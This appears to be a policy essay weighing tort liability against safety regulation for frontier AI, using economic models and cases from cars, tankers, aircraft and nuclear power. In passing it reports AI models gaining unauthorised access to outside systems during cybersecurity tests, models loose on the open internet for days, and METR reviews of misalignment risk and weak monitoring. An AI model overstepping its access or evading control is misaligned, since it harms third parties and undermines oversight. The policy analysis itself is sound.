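If the judge granted the request, someone would have to decide what "more capable" means. The parties could dispute every new model for years in a court with no technical staff of its own. The order would also leave every other developer free to continue. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported scepticism among lawyers about whether anyone can sue to stop AI before a disaster.

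A narrower injunction would fit the evidence better. For example, the judge could forbid the companies from running hacking tests or unattended agents unless an outside expert had checked the containment and monitoring. Engineers could follow such an order, and past incidents would justify it. It would amount to a technical mandate for five companies, enforced by punishment for contempt of court.

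State attorneys general are seeking similar orders and generally do not have to show that they lost money themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection law. In September it asked the judge to order the company to stop building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that, so the condition could amount to a complete ban.

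Bot Mutiny notes a CBS News report of a separate lawsuit that instead accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company has a much better answer to that accusation if a court or statute required it to slow down than if it arranged the slowdown with its competitors.

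## The economic case for choosing one or the other

A judge can order a company to monitor its AI agents, a statute can require it, or the company can do it to avoid paying damages. Economists compare such approaches by their total cost, which includes the precautions, the harm that still happens and the expense of running the legal system. The standard comparison is by an economist at Harvard Law School. Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), argued that the choice depends on four things:

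1. If firms know more than the government about a risk and how to reduce it, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
2. If a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, regulation has the advantage, because the threat of damages beyond the firm's assets has no effect on it.
3. If a firm might escape a lawsuit for harm it caused, regulation again has the advantage.
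4. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator also has to supervise firms that never cause one.

### Three kinds of AI harm

Liability works fairly well for serious injuries from chatbots, such as the deaths that led to the *Raine* and *Garcia* lawsuits. OpenAI has the conversations and can measure how often a new filter would interrupt users who are not at risk, which no regulator could do without its help. It can afford damages for an individual death. The family knows of the death, and the logs contain the chatbot's replies. A few dozen lawsuits are expensive, but an agency that reviewed every change to every chatbot would probably cost more.

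The case for liability is weaker when a chatbot's maker is a start-up with too little money to pay damages, or when the injury is mild. A teenager who sleeps badly and sees less of her friends because of a chatbot is unlikely to sue, so a rule about default settings would protect her better.

The main problem with liability for biased hiring tools is that firms escape lawsuits. Suppose a tool reduces 10,000 applicants' chances of getting a €40,000-a-year job by one percentage point each. The total loss in first-year pay is €4 million, but each applicant loses only €400 on average and probably never learns why. Van der Merwe and colleagues list harm spread across many victims as one of the practical obstacles to tort claims.

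Applicants can sometimes overcome this obstacle by suing together. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. But few rejected applicants are as persistent as Mobley, and most software vendors are much smaller than Workday and less able to pay a large award.

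A hiring tool's vendor also may not know that the tool is biased unless it compares results across groups. Shavell's point about knowledge favours liability only if the firm has the knowledge or a reason to acquire it. A rule that requires testing can produce information the vendor would not otherwise collect. The rule's disadvantage is its administrative cost. If compliance costs €30,000 per vendor, a rule covering 1,000 vendors costs €30 million, whereas ten lawsuits at €1 million each would cost €10 million. The total for lawsuits is lower partly because so many victims never sue.

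For events that kill many people, such as an attack with a biological weapon designed with a model's help, the developer's inability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour regulation. No developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the victims might never find out that the attacker had used AI, especially if it was an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous liability unfair. Administrative cost matters little here because only a few companies train frontier models and the possible harm is large.

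The main economic argument for relying on liability for catastrophes is that developers know more than governments do. This advantage is incomplete, because governments hold classified information about weapons that developers lack.

Shavell's four factors also leave out politics. A company may gain influence over the agency that regulates it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is less vulnerable to this because many courts in different states decide the cases, though companies can also lobby legislatures to limit liability.

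### When the developer cannot pay

A firm is "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Even a very rich firm can be judgment-proof. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. The precaution is worth up to $900 million to society, because it reduces expected harm by that amount (0.9% of $100 billion). But the firm can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected losses by only $180 million (0.9% of $20 billion).

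| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected payment with the precaution | $20 million | $0 |
| What the firm saves by taking the precaution | $180 million | $200 million |

Taking the precaution saves the firm slightly more under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence a firm that took it owes nothing even if the disaster still happens. If the precaution costs $500 million, the firm will skip it under both rules, although taking it would leave society $400 million better off. If it costs $190 million, the firm will take it under negligence but not under strict liability.

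These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The firm cares only about its average financial result and still has its $20 billion when the court gives judgment.
- Everyone knows the probabilities.
- Victims always sue, and they win whenever the law entitles them to.
- Courts treat the precaution as reasonable care and never hold a firm liable for negligence if it took the precaution.
- A negligent firm pays for any disaster that follows. The precaution would have prevented nine out of ten such disasters, so a court would find it more likely than not that the firm's negligence caused this one.

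Jury mistakes could eliminate the advantage of negligence. If juries wrongly held a careful firm liable half the time, its expected payment after taking the precaution would rise to $10 million. The precaution would then save the firm only $190 million, which is what it costs, so the firm would gain nothing by taking it. Such mistakes seem quite likely after a $100 billion disaster, because jurors will sympathize with the victims.

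The first assumption may also be too generous. The leading AI companies are worth far more than $20 billion, but much of that value reflects expected future profits and could disappear after a catastrophe. The $500 million precaution would be worthwhile only if a firm had about $56 billion at stake under strict liability, or $50 billion under negligence.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works even worse for precautions that reduce the size of a disaster rather than its probability. In one of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help the developer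 persuade a jury that it was careful, and its lawyers can use this argument with its managers.

But a negligence rule does not always make a judgment-proof firm careful, as another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows. A firm with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the basic programme costs the firm the least, at $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced one.

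If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the firm will choose it, because spending $50 million avoids all liability. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, because it prevents another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the firm must spend $200 million to avoid liability. It will choose the basic programme instead and risk bankruptcy, so the higher standard produces less care.

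A regulator can avoid the problem by fining the firm for lacking a precaution while the firm still has money. In the example with the $500 million precaution, taking it saves the firm $180 million under strict liability. A guaranteed fine of $400 million for not taking it would raise that saving to $580 million, so the firm would take it. But the regulator would have to know that the precaution exists and works.

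### Insurance, near misses and personal liability

Legislators could instead try to make liability work for judgment-proof firms. The most familiar method is compulsory insurance. Suppose the firm with $20 billion had to buy another $36 billion of cover, and the insurer set the premium at the expected payout. The precaution would cut the premium from $360 million to $36 million, saving the firm $324 million. Added to the $180 million it already saves under strict liability, the total is $504 million, just enough to justify the $500 million precaution without insuring the whole $100 billion.

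The insurer would have to estimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened, and check that the firm had really taken the precaution. If it could do neither, it might charge the same premium whatever the firm did, and the firm would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurers may also refuse to offer that much cover. The government could promise to pay the largest claims, but taxpayers would then bear the risk and the premium would again be too low. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on experience with cybersecurity, also doubt that liability and insurance can be the main way to make AI safe.

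Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller incidents that could have been catastrophes, so that a firm pays for the catastrophic risk while it can still afford to. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of a near miss and a 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster, and the precaution reduces both risks by nine-tenths. Since the firm can pay only $20 billion of the $100 billion, its expected unpaid harm is $800 million (1% of $80 billion). A court could recover this by charging $8 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. The precaution would then save the firm $720 million in expected punitive damages and $180 million in expected ordinary damages. The total of $900 million equals the precaution's value to society.

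This is an elegant solution, but the court would have to estimate how often such a near miss turns into a catastrophe, and the estimate would be largely guesswork. Some catastrophes might also come without any near miss that a court could punish. American law limits punitive damages too. They normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow them to reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $1 million in the July 2026 breach, a court would therefore usually have to keep punitive damages below $10 million. A developer that could owe $8 billion for a near miss would also have a very strong reason not to discover or report one.

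Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if their company had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate its risks. Ten directors with $100 million each would add only $1 billion to the firm's $20 billion, so the precaution would be worth just $9 million more under strict liability. But the rule could affect decisions much more than those figures suggest, because the directors would be spending the company's money to protect their own.

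The company could weaken this incentive by buying insurance for its directors, unless the law prohibited it. Capable people might refuse to serve as directors, and those who agreed might look for the most lenient evaluator that a court would accept as independent.

### Whether liability makes developers hide what they know

Weil argues that liability uses developers' knowledge better than regulation does. A firm that complies with a rule has little reason to do more, and after its product is approved, it has less reason to keep improving safety. Liability gives the firm a reason to look for new precautions for as long as the product is in use, because it must pay for future harm.

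Ramakrishnan replies that liability also gives developers a reason not to test their models for harm. A company can use test results to show that it was careful, but the same results can help a claimant prove that the model causes harm and that the company knew, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have similar incentives, but regulators can penalise them for failing to test or report. AI developers face much less of this pressure.

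Strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that the company knew of a risk could still increase the damages. It could make matters worse by encouraging developers to publish model weights, which is the riskier form of release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what users do, and these may help victims trace an attack to the model. Publishing the weights makes tracing harder, so it may reduce the developer's liability. Under negligence, the developer also has to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless, a concern that strict liability removes.

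Ramakrishnan also worries that a firm facing ruin may gamble. Suppose a developer with $20 billion expects to lose a $30 billion lawsuit in three years. If it works cautiously and earns $1 billion, it will still go bankrupt and its shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a powerful model with a 20% chance of earning $15 billion, the shareholders have a 20% chance of keeping $5 billion. The new model might cause another disaster, but the threat of further damages would not deter a firm that already can't pay for the first one. A regulator could prevent this if it had the power to stop the release.

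These arguments concern incentives, which companies do not always follow. Anthropic published an unflattering account of its own safeguards in August 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for 11 months, and the company downgraded an assessment it had made in February. This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits does not prevent every damaging disclosure, but it cannot show how many other problems companies have failed to investigate or report.

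Another case suggests that outside review helps. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It might have discovered its mistake eventually, but it looked again because it had to give METR the records.

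Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability as AI has advanced. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that they were now emerging, and that liability could not remain the main way of dealing with them. Legislatures could reduce the disclosure problem by adding damages when a developer fails to investigate or report a harmful incident. This might work for ordinary injuries, but it would make no difference to a firm that already owed more than it could pay.

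### What an outside evaluator could verify

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much of a developer's knowledge can reach outsiders without a lawsuit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. One supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, though the report lists the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations.

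In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions during its checks.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

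The outside reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's reasons supported its conclusion, but neither they nor Anthropic could establish that the models were aligned. A regulator that approved the models because of their limited abilities would need to reassess them whenever those abilities improved.

METR has since had much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the private report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed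 Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which a reader with only public information could not have checked.

Anthropic could still redact confidential information, as it did with most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its research. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. If that was the reason for the redactions, protection from lawsuits would not have made the evidence public, but a regulator with a duty of confidentiality could require the company to hand it over.

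Better access also won't help much if companies' claims are too vague to test. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current claims about losing control of AI have this problem. Cotra wants evaluators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Companies would also learn which of their competitors' precautions work.

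Evaluators may have reasons to be lenient with AI companies. Ramakrishnan notes that many evaluators used to work for these companies and that their organisations depend on the companies for access. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties do not always prevent a frank assessment. But a company that dislikes an assessment can decline to arrange the next one unless the law gives the evaluator a right of access.

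### Why uncertainty favours using both

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) examines what happens when a government uses rules and liability together. The regulator in the model lacks perfect information about the risks, so a single standard can be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Liability can make the more dangerous firms take more care than the standard requires, but its effect is too weak if firms might escape suit or be unable to pay. Neither approach is always better, and the model generally favours using both.

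Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason to combine regulation with liability in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Even if every firm can pay and every victim sues, firms may take the wrong amount of care under negligence law when they do not know how much courts will require. They found that a regulatory minimum can correct this, and that it should be lower than the standard a government would set using regulation alone. The two instruments are then complements, because each makes the other work better.

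An example shows how this can happen. A developer can choose between three levels of safety testing before releasing a model:

| Testing | Cost | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $1 million | $20 million | $21 million |
| Medium | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| Thorough | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million |

Thorough testing is best for society. If the developer knew that courts would require thorough testing, it would spend the $8 million and owe nothing. But suppose it thinks courts are equally likely to require light, medium or thorough testing. With medium testing, it has a one-in-three chance of being liable for the remaining $10 million of expected harm. Its total expected cost is about $7.3 million, so it chooses medium testing.

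Now suppose a regulator requires at least medium testing, and courts treat any breach of that rule as negligence. The developer no longer expects a court to accept light testing, and thinks medium and thorough are equally likely to be the standard. Its chance of liability with medium testing rises to one in two, which brings its expected cost to $9 million. Thorough testing still costs $8 million, so the developer chooses it, although the rule requires only medium testing.

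The argument for combining minimum safety rules with liability fits AI well because nobody yet knows what courts will accept as reasonable care in training or testing a frontier model. A regulator could require some basic testing and monitoring without identifying the best precautions. But if courts treated compliance as a complete defence, the rules would not produce care beyond the minimum, since a developer could stop at the required testing and owe nothing. Minimum rules also would not help where uncertainty made firms too cautious, for example if they avoided useful releases because a jury might be unusually strict.

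## What mandates and liability have done in other industries

Economists can predict how a safety rule or the threat of a lawsuit should change a firm's behaviour, but only experience shows how large the change is. Cars and smartphones provide evidence about mandates, and medical implants and small aircraft about liability. Lawmakers have applied both to oil tankers and nuclear power.

### Cars

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) is a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. It estimates that the technologies covered by federal vehicle standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. The total benefits, including quality of life, came to $17.3 trillion, and the technologies cost consumers about $1 trillion.

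NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with all the lives saved by vehicle safety technology. The report by Simons and colleagues attributes only 552,174 of those lives (64%) to the standards, and the rest to carmakers that installed the technology voluntarily. To divide the credit, they looked at the share of new cars that had a technology just before the agency proposed requiring it, and assumed that without the standard, the share would have stayed the same in every later year. If 30% had it, they credited the standard with the other 70% once every new car had it.

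That assumption tends to overstate what the standards achieved, because voluntary adoption often keeps growing. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, was in 16.8% of light trucks and vans in 2004 and 49.4% in 2007. It became compulsory only with the 2012 model year, and by then many more vehicles would probably have had it anyway. But some carmakers may have installed it early because they expected a rule, feared lawsuits or wanted better safety ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has published crash ratings since 1995. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) credits those ratings with saving more lives than the federal standards alone would have.

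Seat belts show how much a mandate can depend on the people who use the product. An earlier agency estimate credited belts with 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Cars had been required to have belts since 1968, but fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983. By 2007, after states had passed laws requiring people to buckle up, more than 80% did. Part of the credit therefore belongs to those laws.

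### Whether drivers took more risks

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to car safety standards, that drivers who feel better protected may drive faster and put pedestrians at greater risk. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after the first standards, which required features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he concluded that the standards had not reduced total deaths, because more deaths outside cars offset the fall in deaths inside them.

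Most early re-examinations disagreed about the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used national trends over time. They found some offsetting but concluded that the protection from the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with more detailed data and found little or no offsetting.

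Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, studied records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. His *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) found that cars required to meet the standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

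A later study, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006), supported Peltzman. It followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including about 270 who switched to a car with airbags. Careful drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, so a simple comparison would have made the devices look better than they were. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

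But the sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. If about a fifth of the cars had airbags, one would expect about three of those accidents to involve them. An airbag that prevented 20% of injuries would have prevented injury in less than one accident in the sample. A study this small could easily miss a benefit that was large nationwide.

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) object more broadly that most safety research uses police crash records, which leave out trips without a crash. These records can show whether an airbag helps in a crash, but not whether having one makes the driver more likely to crash. The criticism also applies to NHTSA, which bases its estimates on the crash records of vehicles with each technology. Maheshri and Winston also point out that the US road death rate fell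 by about 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, so it was falling long before the standards began.

The standards still look worthwhile. Simons and colleagues attribute $10.9 trillion of benefits and $586 billion of costs to them. If riskier driving had cancelled nine-tenths of those benefits, the remaining $1.1 trillion would still be almost twice the cost.

AI developers and users might respond to safeguards much as Peltzman thought drivers did. A company with a well-tested shutdown system might let more agents run unattended, and a recruiter might check rankings less carefully because the hiring tool had passed an assessment. The extra risk would often fall on bystanders, as it did on pedestrians in Peltzman's study. It would also be harder to measure than it is for cars. NHTSA can compare thousands of crashes involving similar vehicles built just before and just after a change, but serious AI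 incidents are still rare and developers replace their models every few months.

### The smartphone kill switch

California's SB 962 requires a kill switch in smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. Owners must be able to disable a stolen phone remotely, which makes it useless to the thief, but they may turn the feature off (Morgan Lewis, *California's New Kill-Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves*, 2014).

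Phone thefts in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to Consumer Reports figures in CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). The whole fall came before manufacturers had to comply with the kill-switch law, though supporters cited it as good news for the law. Apple had introduced a lock for stolen iPhones in September 2013, months before the bill existed. Prosecutors in San Francisco and New York had been pressing manufacturers to add one, so the threat of legislation may have helped.

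The lock itself probably reduced theft. In New York City, robberies of Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier, while thefts of Samsung products rose by more than 40%. Some thieves seem to have switched to phones they could still resell. The argument for a mandate is that it extends the lock to phones from manufacturers that have not yet added one, which leaves thieves fewer alternatives.

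In San Francisco, phone thefts halved between 2013 and 2017. District Attorney George Gascón, who had campaigned for California's kill-switch law, credited it for the drop, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. This is weak evidence without a comparison city, and a good one would be hard to find because other states got the same phones. CalWatchdog reports that manufacturers planned to meet California's standard in most phones sold nationwide rather than make a separate model for California, which made the law more useful.

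Some of the figures used to argue for the law were even weaker. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* traced a claim that 113 smartphones are lost or stolen every minute to publicity from a company that sells phone insurance. That rate would mean 59 million phones a year.

The phone kill switch depends on three conditions that an AI shutdown may not meet. The owner soon notices that the phone is missing, the phone has to contact the manufacturer's servers before anyone can use it again, and locking it removes the thief's reason for taking it. By contrast, OpenAI's models were on the open internet for days in July 2026 before anyone stopped them, and a downloaded model never has to contact its developer's servers. The comparison works best for a model that a company hosts itself, because the company can control it through its own servers. California's experience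 with phones suggests that a state requirement could spread nationwide.

### Implants and the cost of supplying them

In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won most of the cases, but they were expensive to defend. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

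In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used this episode to measure how liability affects invention. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in affected and unaffected fields before and after the suppliers' legal risk rose. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers could stop serving the implant makers and continue the rest of their business.

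The study is good evidence that liability can harm firms that nobody has sued. But it counts inventions, so it does not show whether patients were better or worse off. Some of the implants that were never developed would have helped people, and others might have failed as Vitek's did. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from many of these lawsuits but left the makers of the implants liable.

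Lawsuits against device makers themselves seem to have a milder effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of lawsuits and product launches at leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other companies making the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. Launches of other kinds of device did not fall, and neither did patenting. Litigation also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices.

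Liability can even encourage research. *Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examined US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Low and moderate liability costs went with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level of liability, research spending as a share of sales was about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been (for example, 4.6% instead of 4%). The data are more than 40 years old, and firms in dangerous industries may do more research for other reasons, but the pattern fits the implant studies. A firm can respond to a manageable legal risk by designing a better product, but if the risk is far larger than the profit, it may be better off leaving the market.

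AI has many suppliers in a position like DuPont's. Suppose a model developer earns $100,000 a year from a start-up that makes software for hospitals, and expects to spend $150,000 a year defending lawsuits over that software. The developer should refuse the business, even if it would win every case. Its own research might continue as before, so a legislator watching only the large laboratories would not notice that the start-up had lost its supplier. General liability for harm from frontier models would have a different effect, because those models are the developers' main business and developers could not easily give them up.

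A law could reduce this problem by distinguishing the supplier of an ordinary component from the developer whose model caused the harm. DuPont did not design the jaw implant. A cloud company that rents out computers is in much the same position, but a developer that trains an agent determines much of how it behaves.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Annual sales of small American aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits in particular, because a company could be sued over a plane it had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most of their liability once an aircraft was 18 years old.

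*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses the age limit to study how owners and pilots responded. People who expect compensation after an accident have less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. Once a plane reached 18, its owner could no longer count on collecting from the manufacturer. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to the passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). People flew a little less, retired older planes, made fewer night flights and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans.

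Tabarrok explains the appeal of this study design in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). A change in liability usually affects both the product and how people use it. Here the manufacturers had built the planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the change mostly affected users.

This is also the study's main limitation. It cannot show whether manufacturers design new planes less carefully when they expect their liability to end after 18 years. It also does not show that the victims of the remaining accidents were better off. AVweb's *GARA* notes that people injured on the ground can still sue the manufacturer after 18 years, as can anyone whose case involves a defect that the manufacturer knowingly concealed from the aviation regulator. Pilots, mechanics and component makers took on more of the legal risk.

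Some AI users control risk as a pilot does. A company that gives an agent access to its payment accounts and administrator passwords can do much more damage than one that gives it access to a calendar, so making the developer pay for all the damage could encourage careless use. But pilots may die from their own mistakes, whereas someone who gives an agent free use of the internet may lose nothing when it does a stranger great harm. Users would therefore need some liability of their own to be as careful as pilots.

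Cessna could not redesign a plane it had sold in 1970, but Anthropic or OpenAI can add a safeguard today to a model it hosts. An age limit on liability would make more sense for a downloaded open-weight model than for a hosted one, although the developer knew when publishing the open-weight model that it could not recall it. The exceptions in the 1994 act would be easier to apply to AI. A law that shielded AI developers could still let bystanders sue, and could withdraw protection from a company that hid what it knew.

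### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which combined a design standard with strict liability. The act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding might pierce the outer hull without releasing oil. Large single-hull tankers could not operate in US waters after 2010, though those with a double bottom or double sides had until 2015.

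Tanker owners and operators were strictly liable for both cleanup and damage. Before a tanker could trade in US waters, its operator had to prove it could pay up to a limit, usually through insurance. For large tankers the original limit was $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 tons. Exxon spent about $2 billion on cleanup alone after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so the limit could be small compared with the harm. But the limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and states could impose their own unlimited liability.

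Spillage in US waters fell between 1991 and 1995, while most tankers still had single hulls. In 1998 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, attributed the fall to several changes. It listed first that owners had become more aware of what a spill could cost them, and it also mentioned stricter inspections by ports and by the companies that charter tankers. This suggests that liability acted faster than the hull rule, which took effect only as owners replaced their ships. But this was an expert judgement, and the committee did not estimate how much each change had contributed.

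The hull rule became easier to evaluate as more double-hull ships entered service. In accidents the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008, double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for tank barges. Double-hull ships were generally newer, so better equipment may explain part of the difference.

These figures concern the size of spills. A double hull does not stop a ship from running aground, as the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Double Hull Tanker Review* points out, so the effect of the hulls can be roughly separated from that of other changes. If, for example, total spillage fell by 80% after every tanker got a double hull, smaller spills would explain a 62% fall, and the number of accidents would have to fall by nearly half to explain the rest. The hulls could not have caused the fall in accidents. Liability could have, but so could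 better navigation, tug escorts or tougher inspections.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of liability. Spills were also declining before the act. Large spills worldwide averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s and nine in the 1980s. Comparing countries might help, because an international agreement extended the double-hull requirement to new tankers everywhere in the 1990s, while liability rules still differed. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in traffic and policing.

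The hull rule also had the usual weaknesses of a design standard. Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* reported that an earlier National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs found none that was best in every kind of accident. The committee later found that some ships had the required double hull but lacked a lengthwise wall dividing their cargo tanks, so they gave less protection than a well-designed double hull would. An AI developer could similarly install a required shutdown system without keeping the records needed to find every copy of a model.

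The requirement to prove ability to pay may be the most useful part of the act for AI. Operators must provide this proof before a voyage, and the Coast Guard can turn away a ship without it, so a lack of money is discovered before a spill rather than after. An AI law could require similar proof before a company releases a frontier model. Insurers would have much less information for judging the risk, though. For tankers, they had decades of spill records and could inspect the ship, and its cargo limited the harm it could cause. Nobody knows a comparable limit for a model that millions of people can use at once.

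### Nuclear power

Nuclear power combines the two approaches more closely. A US plant cannot operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets safety rules and keeps inspectors at each site. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 adds compulsory insurance and a cap on liability, in three layers:

1. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If damage exceeds that, the owner of every covered reactor in the country contributes up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that 95 reactors would provide $15.0 billion, for a total of $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise the total above $16 billion.
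3. Once that money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability helped to attract private investors, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Congress also wanted victims to receive some compensation. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies that benefit from the act, explains that a large accident could otherwise have bankrupted the operator and left victims unpaid. For a sufficiently serious accident, the act provides a kind of no-fault cover, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

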